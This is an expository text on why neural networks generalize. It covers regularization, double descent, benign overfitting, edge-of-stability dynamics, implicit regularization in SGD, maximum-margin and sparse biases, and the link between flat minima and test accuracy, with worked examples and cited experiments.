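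In the two-weight network, adding ½λ(a² + b²) to the training loss reduces the curve of minima to two points, where a and b are equal and ab = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, both weights are about 0.95, or both about −0.95, and the training loss is 0.005 above its lowest value. If the source's answers average 0.9, this solution is exactly right. If they average 1.2, the penalty raises the excess expected loss from 0.02 to 0.045. Penalizing large weights therefore lowers the expected loss only when smaller weights fit the source better.

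Data augmentation adds the information that a cat is still a cat after a small shift or a reflection. A network that has memorized accidental details of one image may get the shifted copy wrong, and then the gradient is no longer zero. In the example with random bits, the equivalent would be to add examples in which the untested bit is 1, so that SGD could correct the weight.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured how much these methods help when training begins from an ordinary starting point. On CIFAR-10, weight decay alone raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 86.0%, and random cropping alone raised it to 89.3%. On ImageNet, Inception classified 59.8% of the test images correctly without any regularization, 73.0% with augmentation alone, and 77.8% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a layer during training.

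Without explicit regularization, the ImageNet network reached 59.8% test accuracy, about 600 times better than guessing. Early stopping could have raised this to at most 63.2%, the best accuracy at any point in the run, and even that figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from choosing the stopping point on the test images. On CIFAR-10, early stopping gave no visible benefit. Even with weight decay, the Inception network fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

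### A more thorough optimizer

If exact optima can be bad, an optimizer that gets closer to them may do worse. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* compares SGD with L-BFGS, a full-batch method that estimates curvature from recent changes in the weights and the gradient. L-BFGS multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse of the Hessian, which lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in sharply curved ones. It then searches along that direction for the step length with the lowest training loss.

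The experiment used four small networks and 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Three of the networks classified the digits, and the fourth, an autoencoder, compressed each image and reconstructed it. The researchers trained each network from 75 random starts with each optimizer and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

L-BFGS reached a considerably lower training loss than SGD on all four networks. On the three classifiers, its test loss fell and then rose sharply as training continued, while SGD overfitted much less. With early stopping, the two optimizers had similar test losses. The autoencoder did not overfit much with either optimizer, perhaps because its target is the image itself, so there are no mistaken labels to memorize.

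The weights in the L-BFGS solutions were also 1.2 to 2.3 times as widely spread, depending on the network. This was true for the autoencoder too, so large weights do not always mean overfitting.

The comparison is a reason not to minimize the training loss as far as possible, but we can't tell from it which feature of SGD protected the classifiers, because L-BFGS differs from SGD in using curvature, full batches and a line search, and it also reached a lower training loss. The researchers chose the stopping points using the test images, so the losses with early stopping are slightly too low for both optimizers.

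### Double descent

The traditional advice was to avoid fitting the training data exactly. Statisticians expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as a model gains weights, first falling as the model captures more of the pattern and then rising as it fits noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin and colleagues argued that adding weights lowers test error again once the model can fit the training data exactly. They called the whole curve double descent and found it in a wide range of models and data sets.

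Linear regression on pure noise shows how it can happen. Take 100 training examples whose answers are random numbers with variance 1, unrelated to the inputs. The best prediction is always zero, so anything else is harm. Give the model m irrelevant features, each drawn from a bell curve, and take the weights with the lowest training error, choosing the shortest weight vector if several are tied. The average squared error that the fit adds on new inputs is m/(99 − m) for m below 99 and 100/(m − 101) for m above 101:

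| Features | Fits the noise exactly | Added error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | no | 1.02 |
| 90 | no | 10 |
| 98 | no | 98 |
| 102 | yes | 100 |
| 200 | yes | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | yes | 0.001 |

With about 100 features, there are hardly any ways to fit the data exactly, and they usually need very large weights. With 100,000 features there are many ways, and the one with the smallest weight norm spreads the noise so thinly that it barely affects predictions on new inputs. All the models with more than 100 features have a training loss of zero, yet the harm from the noise ranges from 100 to 0.001.

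In linear regression, SGD finds this shortest solution without a penalty if the weights start at zero. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues explain that each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so the weights remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly. Any other exact solution is this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, so it is longer. For a single example with input (1, 2) and answer 5, SGD from zero goes to the weights (1, 2), which have length about 2.2. The weights (5, 0) also fit, but their length is 5.

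A shorter weight vector is not always better, though. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted a linear model exactly to images of handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. After they transformed the images with a standard filter, the weight vector of the exact fit was nearly twice as long, but the error fell to 0.6%. Curvature can't explain which exact fit is good in linear regression either, because all exact fits have the same curvature.

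### When fitting noise does no harm

Fitting pure noise harmlessly is easy if there is nothing else to learn. It is harder to fit noisy answers exactly and still learn the pattern, which Bartlett and colleagues named benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) shows when the shortest exact solution predicts almost as well as possible. The inputs must have many more unimportant directions than there are training examples. The variance in those directions must be spread fairly evenly, and its total must be small compared with the number of examples.

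Suppose again that there are 100 examples, and that the answer is a multiple of one relevant feature with variance 1, plus noise with variance 1. Add m irrelevant features whose variances add up to 1. If m is very large, the irrelevant parts of any two training inputs are nearly at right angles, so the model can use them to correct its prediction for each example separately. These corrections affect the relevant weight almost as a weight penalty would, multiplying it by about 100/101, a reduction of about 1%.

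With 100,000 irrelevant features, noise in the relevant weight adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error, and the corrections add only about 0.001. A model that used only the relevant feature would also add about 0.01, so the exact fit is almost as accurate. With 1,000 irrelevant features, the corrections would add 0.11.

Benign overfitting requires demanding conditions. If the pattern is spread evenly over all 100,000 features instead of lying in one strong feature, the shortest exact solution recovers only 0.1% of it on average, because 100 examples cover only 100 of the 100,000 directions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that, in linear regression with the squared loss, benign overfitting generally fails when the true relationship does not match the linear model, and concludes that we should not expect it to be typical in such regression problems.

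Even when fitting the training data exactly does little harm, stopping earlier might still give a lower test error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested this by training networks on 5,600 correctly labeled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars, each randomly labeled as a cat or a dog. They tracked the error on new images of cats and dogs as the networks memorized the cars. In small or shallow networks, this test error eventually rose. In larger and deeper ones, it was lowest after the network had memorized all the cars, and further training did little harm.

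The pattern held with data augmentation, different optimizers and between 10% and 80% random labels. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, the deeper networks still did better than the shallow ones, but some of them got visibly worse late in training. A network can also classify every training image correctly without minimizing the loss exactly, and the training loss was still falling slowly at the end of these runs.

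For a simpler model, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated exactly when early stopping helps. Their model predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, a kernel, like the very wide networks whose weights barely move. One part of the kernel, with strength μ₁, picks up a linear pattern shared by all the examples. The other, with strength μ⋆, lets the model fit each training label individually, like the many irrelevant features in the regression example. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, stopping early helps only when

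μ₁/μ⋆ > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold is 1.03 for 10% random labels and 0.43 for 50%, regardless of the number of examples, so noisier labels make early stopping useful for more kernels. Below the threshold, test error falls until the model fits every label exactly. At the threshold, the exact fit has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. Above it, the right weight penalty achieves the same error, while early stopping only comes close.

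For one kernel examined in detail, the benefit of early stopping was only a few tenths of a percentage point over much of the range. The theory does not explain the deep networks, because a kernel's measure of similarity between inputs stays fixed during training, while a deep network's changes.

Every kernel in this theory reaches zero training loss, yet their test errors differ. Liu and colleagues' two ResNet18 networks both had perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracies were 84.8% and 56.0%. The training loss alone is therefore not enough to identify a good solution. Test performance depends on which of the many low-loss solutions the optimizer reaches, which in turn depends on its starting point and its steps.

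## How step size and gradient noise choose among solutions

In the two-weight network, every point on the curve ab = 1 has the same training loss, 1/8. With very small full-batch steps, the starting point determines where on the curve training ends. Larger steps change the endpoint because they make the sharpest minima unstable and because each finite step strays a little from the smooth downhill path. Gradient noise changes it by continuing to move the weights after they reach the curve.

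### Which minima a step size allows

Close to a minimum, a full-batch gradient step with step size η multiplies the remaining distance in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If the sharpness, the largest such curvature, is above 2/η, any small error in the sharpest direction grows with every step. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima with sharpness below 2/η, unless it lands exactly on a sharper one.

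With η = 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4. The minimum at (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2 and is stable. The minimum at (2, 0.5) has a sharpness of 4.25 and is unstable, because each step multiplies a small error by −1.125. Among minima with positive weights, only those with a between about 0.52 and 1.93 are stable. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20 and the stable range widens to between about 0.22 and 4.47.

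With η = 0.5, the weights start at (2, 0.51), next to an unstable minimum, where ab is too high by 0.02. The error in ab changes sign at every step and grows to about 0.2 after 25 steps. Meanwhile a falls and b rises, which moves the weights to a flatter part of the curve. The error then shrinks, and the weights settle near (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is about 3.76. The loss rises by about 0.02 before falling again.

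### The edge of stability

Real networks do something similar, but for most of the run. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small step size, its sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The loss spiked about 215 steps later.

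The run should then have diverged according to the usual theory, but it didn't. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new edge at 300. So the step size had been limiting the sharpness.

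The same pattern appeared across architectures and tasks, though it was weaker in very wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. Avoiding the edge is possible, but the small steps it requires make training slow. The sharpness of a VGG image network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6, and staying below the limit at that peak requires η below 0.0009. Gradient descent with momentum also has an edge, but at a higher sharpness. In the usual version, which does not multiply the gradient by 1 − β, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9.

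The edge of stability probably explains part of why smaller learning rates led to sharper solutions in Zhang, Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening itself. The two-weight network doesn't show it, and its sharpness settles at 3.76, below the limit of 4. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which training ends with sharpness just below 2/η, as it does in real networks, and proved why.

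### Why overshooting lowers the sharpness

The sharpness stops rising because the swings themselves push it down. Let u be the sharpest direction, S the sharpness and x the current displacement along u from the middle of the swing. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary slope. The second reverses the displacement, and its effects cancel over time because x changes sign at every step. The third points toward higher sharpness, so a step against it lowers the sharpness. This effect doesn't cancel, because the term depends on x², which is positive on both sides of the swing. Damian, Nichani and Lee worked this out in 2023 and called it self-stabilization. Di Carlo and colleagues' account of noise in a valley relies on the same push toward less steep walls. Here the displacement comes from overshooting rather than noise, so the push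 also occurs in full-batch training.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used the expansion to describe the average path without following each swing. If σ² is the average of x², the average position moves along

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, only one value of σ² keeps it there:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

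where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Substituting this value removes from the downhill direction whatever part would raise the sharpness. For example, if −∇L is (3, 4) and ∇S is (0, 2), then σ² is 4 and the path follows (3, 0). They call this path the central flow. Below the edge it is the ordinary smooth downhill path.

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it is numerical. On an image network that Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the real weights for the whole run, while the ordinary smooth path moved steadily away from them. The loss along the central flow falls without interruption, so the short rises in the measured loss come from the swings. Regis and Chewi (2026) extended the method to momentum and Adam in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* and again found a close match.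 These results are all for full-batch training, and there is still no version for minibatches.

### Minibatches and batch sharpness

With minibatches, the full-batch sharpness levels off below 2/η, and the smaller the minibatch, the lower it stays. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for the quantity that does reach 2/η. They call it batch sharpness. For each minibatch, take the curvature of that minibatch's own loss along its own gradient, then average over minibatches with weights proportional to the squared length of the gradient:

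batch sharpness = E[ĝᵀĤĝ] / E[‖ĝ‖²]

where Ĥ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss. Suppose a single weight w has two training examples with losses ½w² and (3/2)w². Their curvatures are 1 and 3, so the full-batch curvature is 2. Their gradients are w and 3w, so the steeper example has nine times the weight, and the batch sharpness for single examples is (1 × 1 + 9 × 3)/10 = 2.8.

In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, batch sharpness rose to 2/η, where η is the step size, and hovered there for every minibatch size and step size tested. Raising η or shrinking the minibatch partway through a run made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled at the new limit. The full-batch sharpness had been below both the old limit and the new one, so it can't have caused the spike.

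The test matters because SGD jitters even on a stable parabola. If the jitter comes only from noise, a larger step just widens it somewhat, but if curvature is limiting the step size, a larger step moves the weights to another region.

Still, a batch sharpness of 2/η is only an approximate boundary between stable and unstable training. Above it, a step raises the loss, on average, on the minibatch used to compute that step. In the example above, this happens once η exceeds 0.71, but the average of w² keeps shrinking until η exceeds 0.8. The evidence for batch sharpness is mainly experimental, and the experiments cover only image classification with plain SGD, without momentum.

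Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explained why the full-batch sharpness settles lower. Let y be the difference between the sharpness and 2/η. The displacement along the sharpest direction then changes at each step as

x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

where ζ is the gradient noise in that direction, with variance σ². The average of x² can stay constant only if the first term shrinks it by as much as the noise adds, which requires y to be negative:

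y ≈ −ησ² / (2E[x²])

The size of the swings depends on a second balance. Let r be the rate at which training would raise the sharpness without the swings, and c the squared length of ∇S. The swings lower the sharpness at a rate of ½cE[x²], so E[x²] must be 2r/c. Combining the two gives

gap below 2/η = ηcσ² / (4r)

Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, halving the minibatch size B should double the gap. In Liao and colleagues' experiments with η = 0.01, a small fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with minibatches of 1,000 and 190.8 with minibatches of 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 with full batches and 131 with minibatches of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank in proportion to B^−1.27, not far from the predicted B^−1.

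Two findings by Andreyev and Beneventano give reason for caution. They measured the same gap on several networks and found no single power law. They also replaced minibatches with full-batch gradients plus Gaussian noise, and the sharpness no longer settled below 2/η. Liao and colleagues' formula needs only the variance of the noise along the sharpest direction, so Gaussian noise with the right variance there should work as well as minibatches. The test doesn't refute the formula, because neither kind of Gaussian noise used necessarily had that variance. One matched SGD's noise only weight by weight, and the other was equally strong in every direction.

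### Which examples the edge favours

The limit on sharpness also changes what the network learns first. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with full batches on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks. When it reached the edge of stability, they split the run into two copies. One kept its step size and stayed at the edge, while the other halved its step size and left the edge for a time. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, correctly labeled images that they had pushed far from the rest, and typical images with the wrong label.

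At the edge, the loss fell faster on the two unusual groups, the distant images and the mislabeled ones, and more slowly on typical images and those near the boundary. A group gains from the edge only if its gradient points along the sharpest direction and stays large. When Kwag and colleagues pushed each distant image in a random direction instead of a common one, that group's gradients no longer lined up and its advantage largely disappeared. When they switched to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes as the probability the network assigns to the right answer approaches one, only the mislabeled images kept the advantage.

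Staying at the edge can speed up the fitting of wrong labels, so it does not always help. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew.

### The penalty hidden in a finite step

The step size also influences the result when training is perfectly stable. A gradient step moves in a straight line, whereas the smooth downhill path bends as the slope changes. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian at the starting point, following the smooth path for a time η leads to approximately

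w − ηg + ½η²Hg

while the gradient step leads to w − ηg. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a slightly different loss whose smooth path goes through the points where gradient descent lands. It needs an extra term whose gradient is ½ηHg, to cancel the difference. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg, so the modified loss is

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

For the loss ½w² with η = 0.1, a gradient step multiplies w by 0.9. The smooth path multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

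Gradient descent thus behaves as if it had a penalty on steep places that nobody put in the loss. In the two-weight network, the modified loss is

1/8 + ½(ab − 1)²(1 + ½η(a² + b²))

The last factor is smaller where a and b are more equal, so the weights drift toward balance as they approach the curve. Starting from (2, 0.25), the weights reach a minimum with sharpness 4.42 when the steps are extremely small, 4.40 when η = 0.1 and 4.16 when η = 0.4. Barrett and Dherin tested the idea on this model with a single training example and found that larger learning rates led to minima with smaller weights.

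The gradient is zero on the curve, and so is the penalty. The penalty can therefore change where the weights reach the curve, but it can't move them along it afterwards. Barrett and Dherin point out that it doesn't help gradient descent escape local minima either. The penalty can also be added to the loss explicitly, with a chosen strength. When Barrett and Dherin did this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose by more than 12%. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (Dash, Abdi and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar penalty into optimizers that use curvature.

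Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the version for minibatches. They considered one epoch of m minibatches and averaged the final weights over every order in which the minibatches could come. In a given order, each minibatch's gradient already reflects the steps on the minibatches before it. Averaged over all orders, every pair of different minibatches contributes equally, but no minibatch reacts to its own step. A smooth path would include those reactions, and their absence acts as a penalty. The modified loss is

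L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4) · (average of ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖² over the m minibatches)

where ∇L_k is the gradient on minibatch k. The last term is new. It is large where the minibatches disagree, and it grows roughly as η/B when B is small. For single examples in the two-weight network, it equals (η/16)(a² + b²) at every point of the curve. With η = 0.1 this is 0.027 at (2, 0.5) and 0.0125 at (1, 1), so the points on the curve are no longer equally good, and the lowest is (1, 1). At an interpolating solution the term vanishes.

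*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) analyses individual steps instead of averaging over orders. Each step follows the smooth path on the current minibatch's loss plus η/4 times the squared length of that minibatch's gradient.

The modified-loss approximation fails when the step size is too large for the curvature. On a parabola with curvature h, gradient steps overshoot the minimum once ηh exceeds 1, but a smooth path never crosses it. At the edge of stability, where ηh is 2, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −1, whereas following the modified loss would give a factor of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the modified loss was slightly more accurate than the original loss during stable training but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the departure from the smooth path occurs.

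The minibatch version is less reliable because it treats a whole epoch as one short interval, which requires ηn/B to be small. For 50,000 images, minibatches of 128 and η = 0.1, ηn/B is about 39. Smith and colleagues call the assumption "an extreme approximation". They also found that adding the penalty explicitly could improve test accuracy at small learning rates. This is good evidence that the penalty is useful, but weaker evidence that it explains how ordinary SGD behaves.

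### Drift along the minima

In the two-weight network we can see what noise does without any approximation. Let e be the error of the prediction on the current minibatch, that is, ab minus the answer (or the average answer). One step changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea. If we square both and subtract, the terms with a single η cancel, which leaves

a² − b² ← (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²)

So every step with a nonzero error shrinks the imbalance between the weights, whether the error is positive or negative. With infinitely small steps, the imbalance would never change. This shrinkage also moved the weights from (2, 0.51) to (1.86, 0.54) in the unstable run above. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) build a general theory from the identity above in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*.

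Full-batch gradient descent stops on the curve because e is zero there. SGD on single examples keeps moving because e is about −0.5 or 0.5 at each step. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the imbalance by about 0.9975, which halves it in about 277 steps. On average, halving takes fewer steps than this, because ab jitters around 1 and the typical error is slightly larger than 0.5.

When the weights start at (2, 0.5), the sharpness falls from 4.25 to about 2.7 after 277 steps and 2.2 after 554, and it approaches 2 as the weights approach (1, 1). The speed is proportional to η², so with η = 0.05 the difference between the squared weights takes about 1,109 steps to halve. The training loss barely reflects this change, because it stays near the same noise floor and falls only slightly as the valley widens.

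If both answers were 1, SGD would also stop on the curve. Randomly adding 0.5 to the answer or subtracting 0.5 from it at each step would restart the drift.

This trick is called label noise, and it has the same effect in larger networks. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) explains how. Once the training error is zero, the noise makes the weights jitter in the directions that change the predictions, but the pull back toward a good fit limits the jitter to about √η. No such pull acts in the other directions, so the small average effect of the jitter accumulates there, and the weights drift toward places where the predictions on the training examples are less sensitive to the weights. In the two-weight network, the squared sensitivity is a² + b², which is also the sharpness.

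*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested whether label noise can improve a network that has 100% training accuracy but poor test accuracy. The experiment started SGD from two such sets of weights, one produced by full-batch training and the other a deliberately bad start like those of Liu and colleagues. Each label was then flipped at random with probability 0.2. Both runs moved to flatter solutions. Test accuracy from the full-batch weights reached that of ordinary SGD from a random start, and test accuracy from the deliberately bad weights came within 1% of it.

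Ordinary minibatch noise can't do this, because it is zero at an exact fit. When a network can fit its training data exactly, the noise can only affect which solution SGD finds before the weights reach that fit. Language models don't fit their training data exactly, so the noise continues throughout training.

### Maximum margin

For a few simple models, theorists know exactly which solution training reaches. One is a linear classifier with the logistic or exponential loss, trained on examples that a linear boundary can separate. As with the one-weight classifier, no finite weights minimize this loss. But Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary.

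Take two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), which should both get a positive score. The exponential loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂). Every direction with two positive weights classifies both examples correctly. The maximum-margin direction is (2, 1), which gives them equal scores. Very small steps from zero give, after time t,

w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ln(1 + 4t)

If one example's score falls behind the other's, its exponential term becomes much larger, so the gradient mostly raises that score. The ratio w₂/w₁ approaches 0.5 slowly. It is 0.65 at t = 100, when the loss is 0.012, and still 0.55 at t = 1,000,000, when the loss is about 0.000001. Soudry and colleagues proved that convergence is generally this slow, and they use this to explain why training can keep helping long after the training error has reached zero, even if the validation loss is rising.

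Neither the step size nor the starting point affects the final direction, provided the steps are not too large. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts this with losses that have a finite minimum, such as the squared loss, where the starting point affects the solution. When there are more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions fit the training data, and some of them predict badly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard bounds guarantee good predictions for a classifier with a large margin, so the tendency toward a large margin helps to explain generalization here.

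In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Training leads these networks toward a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, though the margin there may not be the largest possible. In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, the margins kept growing after the networks had fitted the data (cited in *Position*, 2026).

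### Sparse solutions

The other well-understood case is the diagonal linear network, which gives each input feature its own copy of the two-weight network and adds the outputs to predict Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ. It can represent exactly the same functions as a linear model with weights wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, but training it leads to different solutions than training the linear model directly.

In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and answer 5, linear regression started from zero reaches (1, 2), the shortest solution. In the diagonal network, the gradient for each weight is proportional to its partner, so weights that are already large grow faster. If all four weights start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, the products end at about (0.016, 2.49). If they start at 1, the products end at (1.35, 1.82). A small start therefore leads to a sparse solution, in which most products are nearly zero.

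SGD's noise makes the solution even sparser. When the two weights of a pair are equal, a step multiplies both by 1 − ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of the minibatch loss with respect to the product uᵢvᵢ. If noise raises them by 10% on one step and lowers them by 10% on the next, they end up at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of their original size. A hundred such pairs of steps would cut them to 37%. Noise that averages to zero therefore still shrinks the weights, and the run behaves as if it had started from smaller ones.

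Larger steps strengthen this effect. But *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on sparse regression in which large steps consistently improved SGD but harmed full-batch gradient descent. A likely reason is that full-batch gradients are largest for the features that matter, so large steps mainly shrink the weights that should grow. Minibatch noise affects all features more evenly.

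Most earlier analyses of these networks assume extremely small steps, although the interesting effects occur only with fairly large ones. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues avoid this assumption by letting the number of features grow. With normally distributed inputs and a new example at every step, the randomness in the loss and the average curvature then becomes negligible, and both follow curves that can be calculated in advance for any fixed step size. In some of their runs with large steps, the loss rises sharply while the curvature drops, as in the unstable run of the two-weight network.

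Aladrah and colleagues designed a model to bias SGD toward solutions they had chosen beforehand. They replaced the product uv with the formula ½v(3u² − v² + 3), for which SGD's noise favours the values 1 and −1. On a simulated physics problem whose true answers were all 1 or −1, this model did as well as one with a carefully tuned explicit penalty.

A built-in preference like this helps only when it matches how the data were generated. If the true weights in the example above are (0, 2.5), the diagonal network, started from tiny weights, recovers them almost exactly from one example, and linear regression doesn't. If they are (1, 2), linear regression recovers them and the diagonal network doesn't, even though both reach zero training loss.

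## Whether flat minima are good minima

Large steps and gradient noise both tend to move SGD toward flatter minima, and many researchers believe this is why its solutions work well on new inputs. Good arguments support this belief, and it has led to a successful training method. But flatness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a solution to work well on new inputs.

### Flat minima take fewer bits to describe

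*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings in which the error stays almost constant. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argue for such minima because the weights there can be written down less precisely. If the curvature along a weight is h, moving that weight by s from the minimum raises the loss by ½hs². If we accept a rise of ε, the weight can be off by up to √(2ε/h).

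To record a weight that lies between −8 and 8, we can halve the interval repeatedly, each time writing 0 or 1 for the half that contains the weight, and use the middle of the last interval as its value. If the weight can be off by 0.5, the last interval can be 1 wide, which takes 4 bits. If the curvature is 16 times higher, the weight can be off by only 0.125, which takes 6 bits.

A short description limits overfitting because there are few short descriptions. Suppose we fix the code before training and the trained network takes k bits. At most 2^k networks have a description of that length, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new inputs is then within

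√((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of the training error rate. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, this is 6 percentage points for a 100-bit network and 19 points for a 1,000-bit network. For a network with a million weights at one bit each, it is far above 100 points and therefore useless. The argument explains why flatness should help, but it guarantees nothing for a large network unless the description is very short.

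Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method that adds to the training loss an estimate of the number of bits needed to describe the weights. They tested it on 200 noisy points in two classes, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this minimum. Ten networks trained for flatness from the same starting weights were at most 0.25 points above it, and needed only one of their 20 hidden neurons. Because one neuron was enough for this task, the result is weak evidence about harder ones.

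### Adding noise to the weights

Instead of rounding the weights, we can add random noise to them. This leads to a family of guarantees called PAC-Bayes bounds. Before training, choose reference weights w₀ and a noise level σ. After training, add bell-curve noise of that level to every weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the noisy network's average error rate on new inputs is at most its average training error rate plus

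√((‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

where ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance between the trained and reference weights. Take 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a distance of 10. The extra term is 22 percentage points for σ = 0.1 and 11 points for σ = 0.2. At a flat minimum we can use the larger σ without raising the training error much, so the guarantee is better.

In this bound, flatness matters only relative to the distance between the weights and the reference point. If a network tolerates twice as much noise but its weights are twice as far from that point, the bound's extra term is the same. The bound applies to the network with noise added to its weights, not to the trained weights themselves. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful bound for a neural network by adjusting the noise to the trained weights, but most such bounds are too loose to be informative.

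### Large minibatches and sharp minima

The idea became popular again through an experiment on minibatch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam, using minibatches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data. They repeated every run from five random starts and trained until the loss stopped improving.

To measure sharpness, they let every weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the highest loss within that range. The measure is the rise in loss divided by one plus the original loss, as a percentage. The averages were:

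| Network and data | Test accuracy, 256 examples | Test accuracy, 10% of data | Sharpness, 256 examples | Sharpness, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
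| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. Test accuracy did not rise and then fall during the runs, so early stopping would not have closed the gap in test accuracy between small and large minibatches. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise of small minibatches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while with large minibatches the weights stay there. The large-minibatch solutions were steep in only about 5% of directions. Data augmentation and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp, so sharpness and test accuracy do not always change together.

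Training with large minibatches also took far fewer steps. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 195 steps with 256 images each, but only 10 steps with 5,000. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that the number of steps was the real cause of the accuracy gap. When they made the minibatch k times larger, they trained for k times as many epochs and multiplied the learning rate by √k. They also changed batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using averages over the minibatch, to compute those averages over small groups within the large minibatch. Together these changes eliminated the accuracy gap.

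Hoffer and colleagues also found that training longer at the high initial learning rate improved the final accuracy, even when the validation error had stopped falling. So a run whose loss has levelled off, like those of Keskar and colleagues, may still benefit from more steps. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes another remedy, which is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the minibatch size after a gradual warm-up. On ImageNet, this caused no loss of accuracy with minibatches of up to 8,192 images.

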